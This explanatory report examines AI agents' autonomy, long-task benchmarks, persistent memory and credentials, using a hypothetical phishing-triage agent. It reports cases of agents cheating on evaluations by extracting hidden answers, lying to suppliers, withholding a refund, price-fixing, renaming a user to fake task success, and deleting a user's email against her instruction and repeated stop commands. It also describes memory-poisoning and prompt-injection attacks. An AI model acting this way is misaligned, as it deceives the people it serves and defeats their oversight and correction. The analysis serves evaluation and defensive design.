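A single level suits an agent that does one thing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products and found that most operate across a range. ChatGPT Agent runs from level 2 to level 4. On several business platforms, the user builds an agent step by step with some AI help, at level 1 or 2. The finished agent then operates at levels 3 to 5, responding to events such as a new email. The index relies on public information rather than tests of the products'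 behavior, but testing seems unlikely to reduce the spread.

Microsoft's phishing agent works at more than one level of autonomy. It closes false alarms at roughly the observer level but leaves quarantining to the security team. An autonomy certificate would have to list the agent's maximum level, which is 5. An agent that could also delete mail and lock accounts without approval would get the same number, even though its mistakes could do far more harm.

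Giving each action its own level would be more informative. Reavis raises this possibility but worries that it could make the framework unwieldy. He also suggests that an agent's level could change with circumstances, so that an agent that normally acts alone within set limits would need approval for everything during a security incident. The phishing agent could close ordinary reports by itself, ask before quarantining anything, and ask about every report during an attack. A table with one row per action would describe this well enough, at least while the list of permitted actions is short.

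Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, go further and offer a formula for how much autonomy each security task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, from 0 (manual) to 1 (fully autonomous). C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system, all on the same scale, and the two λs are weights. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and trust is 0.6. Sorting phishing reports, with complexity and risk both at 0.2, gets an autonomy of 0.92. Locking accounts, with the same complexity but a risk of 0.9, gets 0.78. On the paper's scale, 0.78 means the agent acts by itself and analysts handle the exceptions.

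The formula gets the order right but seems to allow too much autonomy for risky actions. If trust is 1, autonomy is 1 regardless of the risk. A team could trust its agent completely on the evidence so far and still want to be asked before the agent locks the finance director's account. The paper's worked examples are more cautious, with autonomy of 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking a known malicious address, 0.4 to 0.7 for classifying phishing with human review, and 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating an attack that exploits a previously unknown flaw.

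### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents by how much of the program the model controls. Their scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that creates and runs new code. The researchers, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argue that nobody should build agents at the top of this scale.

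"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" sorts claims about agents from research, product marketing and news reports under 14 values, such as efficiency, privacy and safety, and examines how each changes as people hand over control. It finds that both the benefits and the risks grow for efficiency and assistance, while the risks grow for safety, security and privacy. Below the top level of autonomy, developers decide which functions the agent can use, so they can block actions such as contacting outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes its own code and could cause a breach that its developers never foresaw.

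Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The researchers see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify such risks and prefer agents that leave people some control.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that fully autonomous AI could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. They answer that even very general AI should remain under some human control. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but describe two exceptions. One is when human involvement might make the result worse, for instance because the material is too complex for the user to follow. The other is when the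 agent works in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world.

The first exception may be realistic. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts working alone caught about as much of the phishing as an agent with Microsoft's estimated accuracy would. The 1980 case is a strong argument for human checks on actions that are catastrophic and impossible to undo, but a security team can learn little from it about closing a phishing report. The paper's analysis is also qualitative. It gives good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but some benefits rise too, and the right level of autonomy depends on the relative size of the risks and benefits, which the analysis doesn't measure.

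Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "fully autonomous". Mitchell and colleagues define it as "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels omits the constraints, so ordinary coding agents already qualify under it. Feng and colleagues judge full autonomy by whether the user can intervene, and Staufer and colleagues place some products on sale at that level. Reavis reserves the top level for agents that can set their own goals, and does not consider it appropriate for companies today. *Defining AI Agents*, citing earlier work, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

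However autonomy is defined, Mitchell and colleagues' call for reliable ways to override an agent seems justified. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the 30 products can run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them.

The phishing agent would be allowed under Mitchell and colleagues' definition, even though it closes reports without being asked, because it can only use the tools its developers chose. Their objection would apply if the security team let it write and run its own scripts on the mail system with no fixed limits on what the scripts could do. If the team set limits that the agent couldn't bypass, it would count as semi-autonomous.

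## How well agents do long and varied work

The phishing agent sorts a reported email in a few minutes. But if the employee has already typed a password into the fake login page, an analyst has to find out where the attacker logged in, which messages they opened, whether they set up a rule to forward new mail, and who they wrote to from the account. This could take a working day or more, and each answer affects what the analyst needs to check next. Before a security team gives an agent an investigation like this, it needs to know how well agents do long, varied work.

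### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the average time of the professionals' successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times, and software checks the results.

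METR describes the next step in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 4 hours. A b of about 1 fits these figures, and the curve then gives the model a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a 32-hour one.

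The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, an agent that sorts phishing reports unattended for a month is repeating a very short task. The investigation of the stolen password would count as long, because nobody can work on all its parts at once.

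The people METR times are new to each task, like new hires or freelancers. An analyst who already knows the company's mail system would be quicker, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can probably do less than two hours of that analyst's normal work. The tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and results that software can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

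### The newest estimates

METR's time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's account of METR's data, but the individual estimates have become much less certain as models have improved. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. METR had already enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, so few are long enough to distinguish the best models from each other. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

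The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, are even more spread out. The model cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's 2026 evaluation shows how much the result depends on how evaluators treat those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
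| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The lowest is probably the most useful for a company deciding what to delegate, because it counts a faked result as a failure.

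METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November it published a broader update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. However, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

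Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from an internal Anthropic index of model capability to estimate that the most powerful models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the old relationship between the index and the time horizon still holds, and the tests that could confirm it don't have enough long tasks.

Two reanalyses from late 2026 examined METR's time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation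 and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the early part of the trend look less impressive and the recent part more so.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

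In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often agents complete tasks from its own researchers on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

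Naam argues from data like these that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

Some of that gap comes from how task length is measured. The researchers who set these tasks know their field well, while the professionals METR times start each task without prior context. Naam notes that METR expected this to make up to a tenfold difference. The gap is also smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents get close to that level on two-to-four-hour tasks, which is perhaps a fifth or a sixth of Mythos Preview's horizon. So real work seems to differ from the benchmark mostly in how often agents fail at short tasks. When an agent fails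 one 16-minute task in five, length is unlikely to be the main problem. Missing context and unclear requests are more likely causes, although Naam tried to correct for ambiguous tasks.

A security team should therefore expect its agent to do worse than the published time horizon suggests. The best estimate would come from running the agent on the team's own closed cases with the outcomes hidden.

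### Why long tasks fail

Errors compound over many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

An agent that makes mistakes on one step in a hundred can cut its rate of uncorrected mistakes to one step in a thousand without making fewer of them, as long as it notices and repairs nine in ten.

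| Slips the agent repairs | Steps that leave an error | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 100 | 37% | 69 |
| Half | 1 in 200 | 61% | 138 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 693 |
| 99 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 6,931 |

The last column works like a time horizon measured in steps, and it grows tenfold when unrepaired errors fall tenfold. At METR's doubling time, a tenfold gain takes about 14 months. In this simple model, an agent could make that gain just by getting better at checking its work, which may be one reason horizons have grown so quickly.

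Real errors are not independent, however. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5's failures clustered on particular tasks, presumably because those tasks needed something it couldn't do or consistently misunderstood.

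The clustering limits how much repair can help. An agent easily notices a command that returns an error message, but it gets no such signal if it wrongly decides early on that a foreign login was the employee on vacation, and every later step then rests on that mistake. Trying again will often produce the same mistake, and asking the same model to review the work may not help either, as Tsegai and colleagues found with security alerts.

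Clustered failures also have a practical advantage. If an agent reliably handles some kinds of work and reliably fails at others, a team can learn which kinds to assign it. With purely random failures, the team would have to check everything.

### Tests built from real jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients commissioned, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The agent has to deliver the finished project. Three people then compare it with the paid professional's work, and the majority decides whether a client would accept it. Scale Labs, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The main score, the automation rate,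 is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best score on the test rose from 2.5% when it came out in October 2025 to 16.1% by July 2026, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464*. That is a rise from about 6 projects to about 39. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder. Scores have risen quickly and newer models have come out since, so the July figure is probably already out of date.

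Models score much higher on GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

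GPT-5.5, the next model in the series, scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, although both this index and GDPval measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The projects in the index are longer, and many need 3D models, audio or video. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, and the model gets the relevant files with the request. Agents seem to be very good at producing a well-specified document and much worse at completing a whole project to a standard a client would pay for.

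Even in the harder test, the agent gets a clear brief. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do a whole job.

TheAgentCompany, which Xu, Song and colleagues published in December 2024, tested agents in a simulated software company with its own chat system, file storage and code repository, where language models played the colleagues. Many of the 175 tasks required the agent to find information on internal sites or ask someone for it. The best agent at first completed 24% of the tasks, and a later version of the paper reported 30% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now several generations old, and current agents would very likely score much higher.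 In one case, an agent couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's. A check on the final result could miss this kind of error.

### Agents that run a business

Running a business also tests how an agent deals with the results of its earlier decisions. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending machine business called Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson described in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Each of these jobs is easy, but doing them consistently over a long period is difficult.

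Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first test, ending with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried the simulation ended with $844. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and then often failed to recover. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed, saw that it was still paying the daily fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the moment when the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, filled up, so forgetting alone doesn't seem to explain them.

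Later models did much better but raised the new problem of misconduct. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a harder second version, which simulates a year of business, with about $8,000. Andon Labs reported that it promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and tried to fix prices with competitors. The score alone would not have revealed this behavior. The behavior was partly a response to the goal, because the model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance.

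In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, named Claudius and running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, sold snacks and other goods from a small fridge. It could search for products, email suppliers, talk to customers on Slack and change prices, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for one. It also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up, and once claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer.

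In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius also got two AI colleagues, a chief executive and a merchandise designer, and better tools, including a system for tracking customers and stock. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare.

Anthropic listed required procedures among the most effective changes. The team made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting anything to a customer, which slowed it down but made its quotes more realistic. The AI chief executive was much less useful. It approved most of the lenient requests it was supposed to control, probably because it ran on a similar model and had the same tendency to please. The models, tools and procedures all changed over the same period, so the project can't show exactly how much each contributed.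 The results still fit the way errors compound over long tasks, because a compulsory check catches mistakes that a reviewer with the same weaknesses would let through.

Claudius, the agent running the shop, was still easy to manipulate. It was ready to agree to a contract for future delivery of onions at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. When The Wall Street Journal put a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic's staff had also tried to trick the agent, so these customers were tougher than most, but a security agent would face people at least as determined.

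In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge of stock, prices and hiring. Andon Labs formally employs the people who work there, which protects them from some of the agent's mistakes. The shop could eventually provide a record of how one agent copes with the same job through several seasons, which the shorter trials lack.

### From doing tasks to holding a role

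A freelance project ends on delivery and a METR task ends when software checks the result, but a role has no such end point. Its holder has to notice work that nobody has assigned, keep promises made weeks earlier, and decide what to leave undone. METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index barely test these skills. Vending-Bench tests some of them, but it has a single goal and a bank balance that shows how well the agent is doing, whereas a security analyst can go months without learning that an investigation missed something.

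Feedback also affects how quickly agents are likely to improve at a role. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and math because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show. This is a reason to expect agents to improve more slowly at judging which investigation matters most than at carrying one out.

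Another problem with months-long tests is that the agent changes while they are running. Project Vend replaced its model more than once, and at the current doubling time an agent's horizon would grow roughly fourfold over an eight-month trial. By the end, a company would have a good record of an agent it no longer used. If it kept the old model throughout, it would be testing a model well behind those its competitors had.

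The security team can avoid much of this problem by giving the phishing agent whole investigations, one at a time. Each would have a question to answer, such as what the attacker did with the stolen password, and an analyst could check the answer against the login records before closing the case. The agent would then do a day's skilled work in one assignment, and the analysts would still decide which cases to open.

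## What persistent memory adds and how it fails

An analyst who investigates a stolen password learns things that help with the next case, such as that the sales team often logs in from abroad. The phishing agent starts each case with the same knowledge unless it has persistent memory, which is information an agent stores and can use after a session ends.

### Why an agent forgets

Using a language model doesn't change it. Its only information about a particular case is the text that the orchestrator sends with each request. The orchestrator may log that text, but the next session starts with only the standing instructions unless someone has arranged to include part of the old text.

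The text also has a maximum length, the context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which average roughly three-quarters of an English word. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, has a window of a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000. A single reported email takes up very little of the window, but an investigation of months of login records could fill it, because every search result stays in the text. Models also tend to get worse as the text gets longer. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this "context rot" and treats it as a second reason to shorten the text, even before the window is full.

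The usual way to shorten an agent's context is compaction, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes how it normally works. When the text reaches a set size, typically 90–95% of the context window, the software around the model prompts it to summarize the work so far. The summary then replaces the old text and the agent continues. Anything missing from the summary no longer reaches the model, even if a log still contains it.

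Compaction can do surprisingly little harm to the work itself. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long programming and research tasks and made them compact either early, at 160,000 tokens, or late, at up to 380,000. With early compaction, OpenAI's models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way, probably because they could reread the files they had written. But on a test of reproducing research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with early compaction and about 0.60 with late compaction.

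### How a note reaches a later case

Compaction only keeps a single session going. To carry something into the next session, a system has to write a note, decide whether to keep it, and later retrieve it by adding it to the text the model reads, because the note can't affect the agent otherwise.

In Microsoft's phishing agent, people control the first two steps, because the agent stores a lesson only if an analyst saves it. An analyst can also record a correction for audit only, without teaching it to the agent. Many other agents write and edit their own notes, which saves people time but means that nobody may have read them.

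Google's Gemini agent has session, semantic, procedural and episodic memory, according to *Google i Meta pokazały właśnie, jak autonomiczne agenty mogą zmienić obraz* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The last three terms come from psychology. The table shows what each kind might hold if the phishing agent took on more of an analyst's job.

| Kind | What it holds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
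| Session | The current case | The stolen account logged in from an unknown address at 3:12 this morning |
| Semantic | Facts | The payroll provider sends mail from two domains |
| Procedural | Ways of working | Look for mail-forwarding rules before resetting the password |
| Episodic | Past events | A fake invoice reached 14 people in March, and two of them typed in passwords |

### What an agent learns from corrections

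OpenAI claims in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) that its shared workplace agents "get better as teams use them" because they have memory and users can correct them. That depends on whether the agents apply corrections to new cases, which is harder than storing the corrections.

*Decision Context* (2026) tests whether agents apply corrections they received on one subject when they work on another. In its opening example, a security analyst tells an agent to always check who has access rights before looking at the network settings. The agent does so for the rest of the session, but the correction is lost when the session ends. Across the benchmark's 71 scenarios, agents with memory systems designed to store facts applied the corrections 12–15% of the time, and those with systems designed to store procedures did so 34–49% of the time. The paper's own method reached 95%, but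 that figure is probably inflated because the same researchers designed the test and the method. The low scores still suggest that an agent can store a correction faithfully and then mostly fail to apply it.

*FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a longer test of 120 financial tasks, such as reviewing a company's accounts or calculating an insurance payout. The tasks cover 20 kinds of work, with six cases of each, in shuffled order. After each task, a grading model scored the result against an expert's marking scheme, and the agent updated its memory after seeing where it had lost points. For comparison, the same agents did the same tasks with their memory wiped before each one. All the agents used the same model, so they differed only in the software around it.

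| Agent software | How its memory works | Score with memory (out of 100) | Gain over no memory | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Keeps skills and project notes, and loads some of them | 89 | 18 | 765,000 |
| Codex | Keeps skills and project notes, and loads some of them | 91 | 19 | 688,000 |
| Letta | Sends its whole core memory with every request | 92 | 18 | 504,000 |
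| GenericAgent | Writes a short file per task, and picks files by title | 83 | 9 | 218,000 |

The gains were 6 to 9 points larger on the last three cases of each kind than on the first three, so the agents seemed to build up experience. They also broke fewer financial compliance rules. But part of the gain probably came from learning the marking scheme, since the grader kept telling the agents how they had lost points.

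*FINCOSMOS* (2026) let an agent with memory retry ten financial tasks that it couldn't pass at first. On the median task, the agent failed 6.3 required checks per session in its first five sessions and 2.6 in the last five before it passed. This shows that practice helps on the same task, but improvement on new tasks would be stronger evidence that memory helps.

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conditions closer to those of a job. The agents worked through several simulated weeks of real news, market data and social media posts, with tasks such as sending an alert before a market moved. Among the five strongest models on each task, the largest source of variation was chance differences between runs of the same model with the same set-up. Some runs went badly throughout because the agent kept sleeping too long or forgot its instruction. A company that tries one long-running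 agent and likes the result may therefore have been lucky.

### Losing the rules on a long run

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. OpenAI then trained a model specifically to remember them, and it stayed within its instructions for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for the problem or the improvement.

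The best-known case involves Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. On 23 February 2026 she posted that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, had been deleting her email. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog and described her screenshots. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction". The screenshots show her telling it to stop three times while it kept running commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

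Fortune reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshots would have trashed everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue's explanation is that a summary left out her rule, but the screenshots show the deletions and not the summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an agent an inbox to review and a similar instruction not to act, then triggered compaction and told the agent to continue. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30, which makes Yue's explanation plausible. The rule was also missing in 47 sessions where the agent deleted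 nothing, so losing a rule makes an accident more likely but not certain.

It is less clear how often compaction loses rules. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations and found that only 17% survived on average. Salle and colleagues looked at 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of the users' instructions survived. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and instructions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small open-weight models on rules unrelated to the rest of the conversation, while many instructions in the real sessions described what to build, which an agent needs to know to continue.

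In the real sessions, compaction lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In an investigation of a stolen password, the agent would probably still know to trace the attacker's logins, but might lose an instruction not to contact the employee. The losses can also add up, because each new summary draws on the previous one. In one of the programming tests, with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth about two. However, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they began.

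### False memories

Besides losing rules through compaction, an agent can pick up false ones from persistent memory. In memory poisoning, someone gets false or hostile text into an agent's memory, where it can affect later work. An ordinary prompt injection has to succeed while the agent is reading the hostile text, but a poisoned memory can take effect weeks later, in a session that contains nothing suspicious, so the cause is harder to find.

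*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested this and got a false memory stored in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and in 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Storing the memory was much easier than using it to change what an agent does. Attacks with that aim succeeded from start to finish between 3% and 66% of the time when the later request was related to the false memory, and at most 5% of the time when it wasn't.

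This pattern is a problem for an agent with a narrow job, because nearly all its later requests are related. If the phishing agent wrote its own notes, an attacker could try to plant one stating that a certain sender is safe, and the agent would probably retrieve it when that sender's next email arrived. Microsoft's agent is much less exposed because an attacker would also have to fool the analyst who must approve each lesson.

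Companies already try to plant instructions in the memory of ordinary assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 such attempts by 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. The companies were legitimate businesses, including a security vendor. Their "Summarize with AI" buttons also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and their success varied between assistants and over time.

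### Honest mistakes and private data

Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. Analysts mostly see the emails that the phishing agent flagged, so most of their corrections will be about false alarms, and hardly any about missed attacks. After six months of such lessons, the agent could be less suspicious than it was at first, even if every lesson was correct. The team can counter this by also adding lessons from the missed attacks it finds when it rechecks closed reports.

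An agent shared by several people can leak private information from its memory. If the phishing agent helps one analyst with a confidential investigation of an employee and stores what it learned, it might reveal this when another analyst asks about the same employee's mailbox. Instructing the agent to be discreet is weak protection, for the same reasons that other instructions fail. Microsoft (2026) recommends in its June guidance that ordinary software control which memories each user or agent can reach, because "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

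### An agent approved in January

A security team might test the phishing agent in January, approve it, and leave the model and the instructions unchanged. By June the agent may still behave quite differently, because its memory now holds six months of lessons. In the test by Deng and colleagues, memory alone raised scores by 9 to 19 points out of 100, but the grader gave prompt, detailed feedback, which a security team rarely does.

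An agent's operating conditions can also change while its memory stays the same. Yue's agent passed weeks of trials on an inbox that was apparently too small to trigger compaction. Approval of an agent should therefore probably state which memory the agent had and how long its test sessions ran, and should lapse when either changes a lot.

### Remedies and their costs

A memory is easiest to check if people can read it. For each correction, the phishing agent's feedback page shows who made it, the agent's first verdict, the analyst's explanation and the resulting lesson. A security administrator can reject a lesson, and the agent then stops using it, but Microsoft lets administrators manage lessons only one at a time. Reviewing lessons this way could become unmanageable for agents that write their own notes. The agent in *FINCOSMOS* made more than 500 edits to its memory in a single round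 of practice.

Expiry dates remove stale notes and limit how long a poisoned one can do harm, but they also remove useful notes. If notes expired after 90 days, the agent would forget what the genuine benefits enrollment email looks like well before the next one arrived a year later.

Separate stores for each user or case keep private data from spreading, but they also stop the agent from linking a new report to an old campaign. A reasonable compromise is to share facts about attackers and keep facts about employees in the case they came from.

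Rules need different treatment because an agent should never lose them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any rule into a list, and add the list to the text after compaction. Over 90% of the rules survived, and the process took at most 13 seconds for a very long conversation. The method reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document the agent had opened. The agent may also ignore a rule it can see. In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule after compaction only cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The orchestrator can do better by refusing every deletion a person hasn't approved, whatever the model's text contains. But someone has to think of such a rule in advance, and a rule like "be tactful with executives" is hard to turn into code.

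None of these measures shows whether the agent still does its job, so the team must also retest it. It could set aside 500 old reports with known answers, 60 of them malicious, and run them through the agent every month with its current memory. An agent that catches 95% of phishing would miss about 3 of the 60, and one that had slipped to 85% would miss about 9. The team must never use these reports for lessons, or the agent will look better than it is. As attackers change their methods, analysts also have to replace older reports with new ones whose answers someone has checked by hand.

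## Accounts, credentials and permissions of an agent

Restricting an agent's access to other systems limits the harm it can do, however badly it misjudges something. For example, a false memory could make the phishing agent trust a dangerous sender, but it couldn't make the agent forward anyone's mail, because the permissions Microsoft recommends don't let it send any.

Before the agent can lock compromised accounts, the team has to decide how to give it access. Lock requests go to the company's directory, the system that manages staff accounts. Each request must include a credential, such as a password or a token, that identifies whose permissions apply. The team can let the agent use an analyst's permissions, which is called delegated access, or create a separate account for the agent, which gives it an agent identity.

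### One locked account, two log entries

Suppose an employee has typed a password into a fake login page, and at 3:12 a.m. the agent concludes that an attacker is using the account.

With delegated access, an analyst clicks "allow" on a consent screen, and the directory issues a token, a string of characters that lets its holder act for that analyst. Weeks later, when the model generates a request to lock the account, the orchestrator attaches the token to it. The directory checks that the analyst may lock accounts, locks the account, and records that the analyst did so at 3:12. The entry doesn't show that the analyst was asleep at the time and the agent made the request. Okta's *Securing AI Agents From Development to Enterprise Scale* (2026), a white paper from a company that sells login systems, states that this kind of set-up authenticates the user and not the agent.

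With an agent identity, the agent signs in to its own account, called something like "phishing-agent", which an administrator has allowed to lock accounts. The log now shows that the agent locked an account, but not whether an analyst, a scheduled check or a line in an attacker's email prompted it. The agent can also lock accounts for someone who isn't allowed to, such as a trainee, because the directory checks only the agent's permissions. Security engineers call a program that people can misuse this way a confused deputy.

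| | Delegated access | Agent identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose permissions apply | The analyst's | Those of the agent's own account |
| Log entry | Analyst locked the account, 3:12 | phishing-agent locked the account, 3:12 |
| What the entry leaves unclear | Whether the analyst or the agent did it | Who asked for it, and whether they were entitled to |
| If the analyst changes jobs | The agent may keep the analyst's old access | Access stays the same, but perhaps nobody is in charge of the agent |

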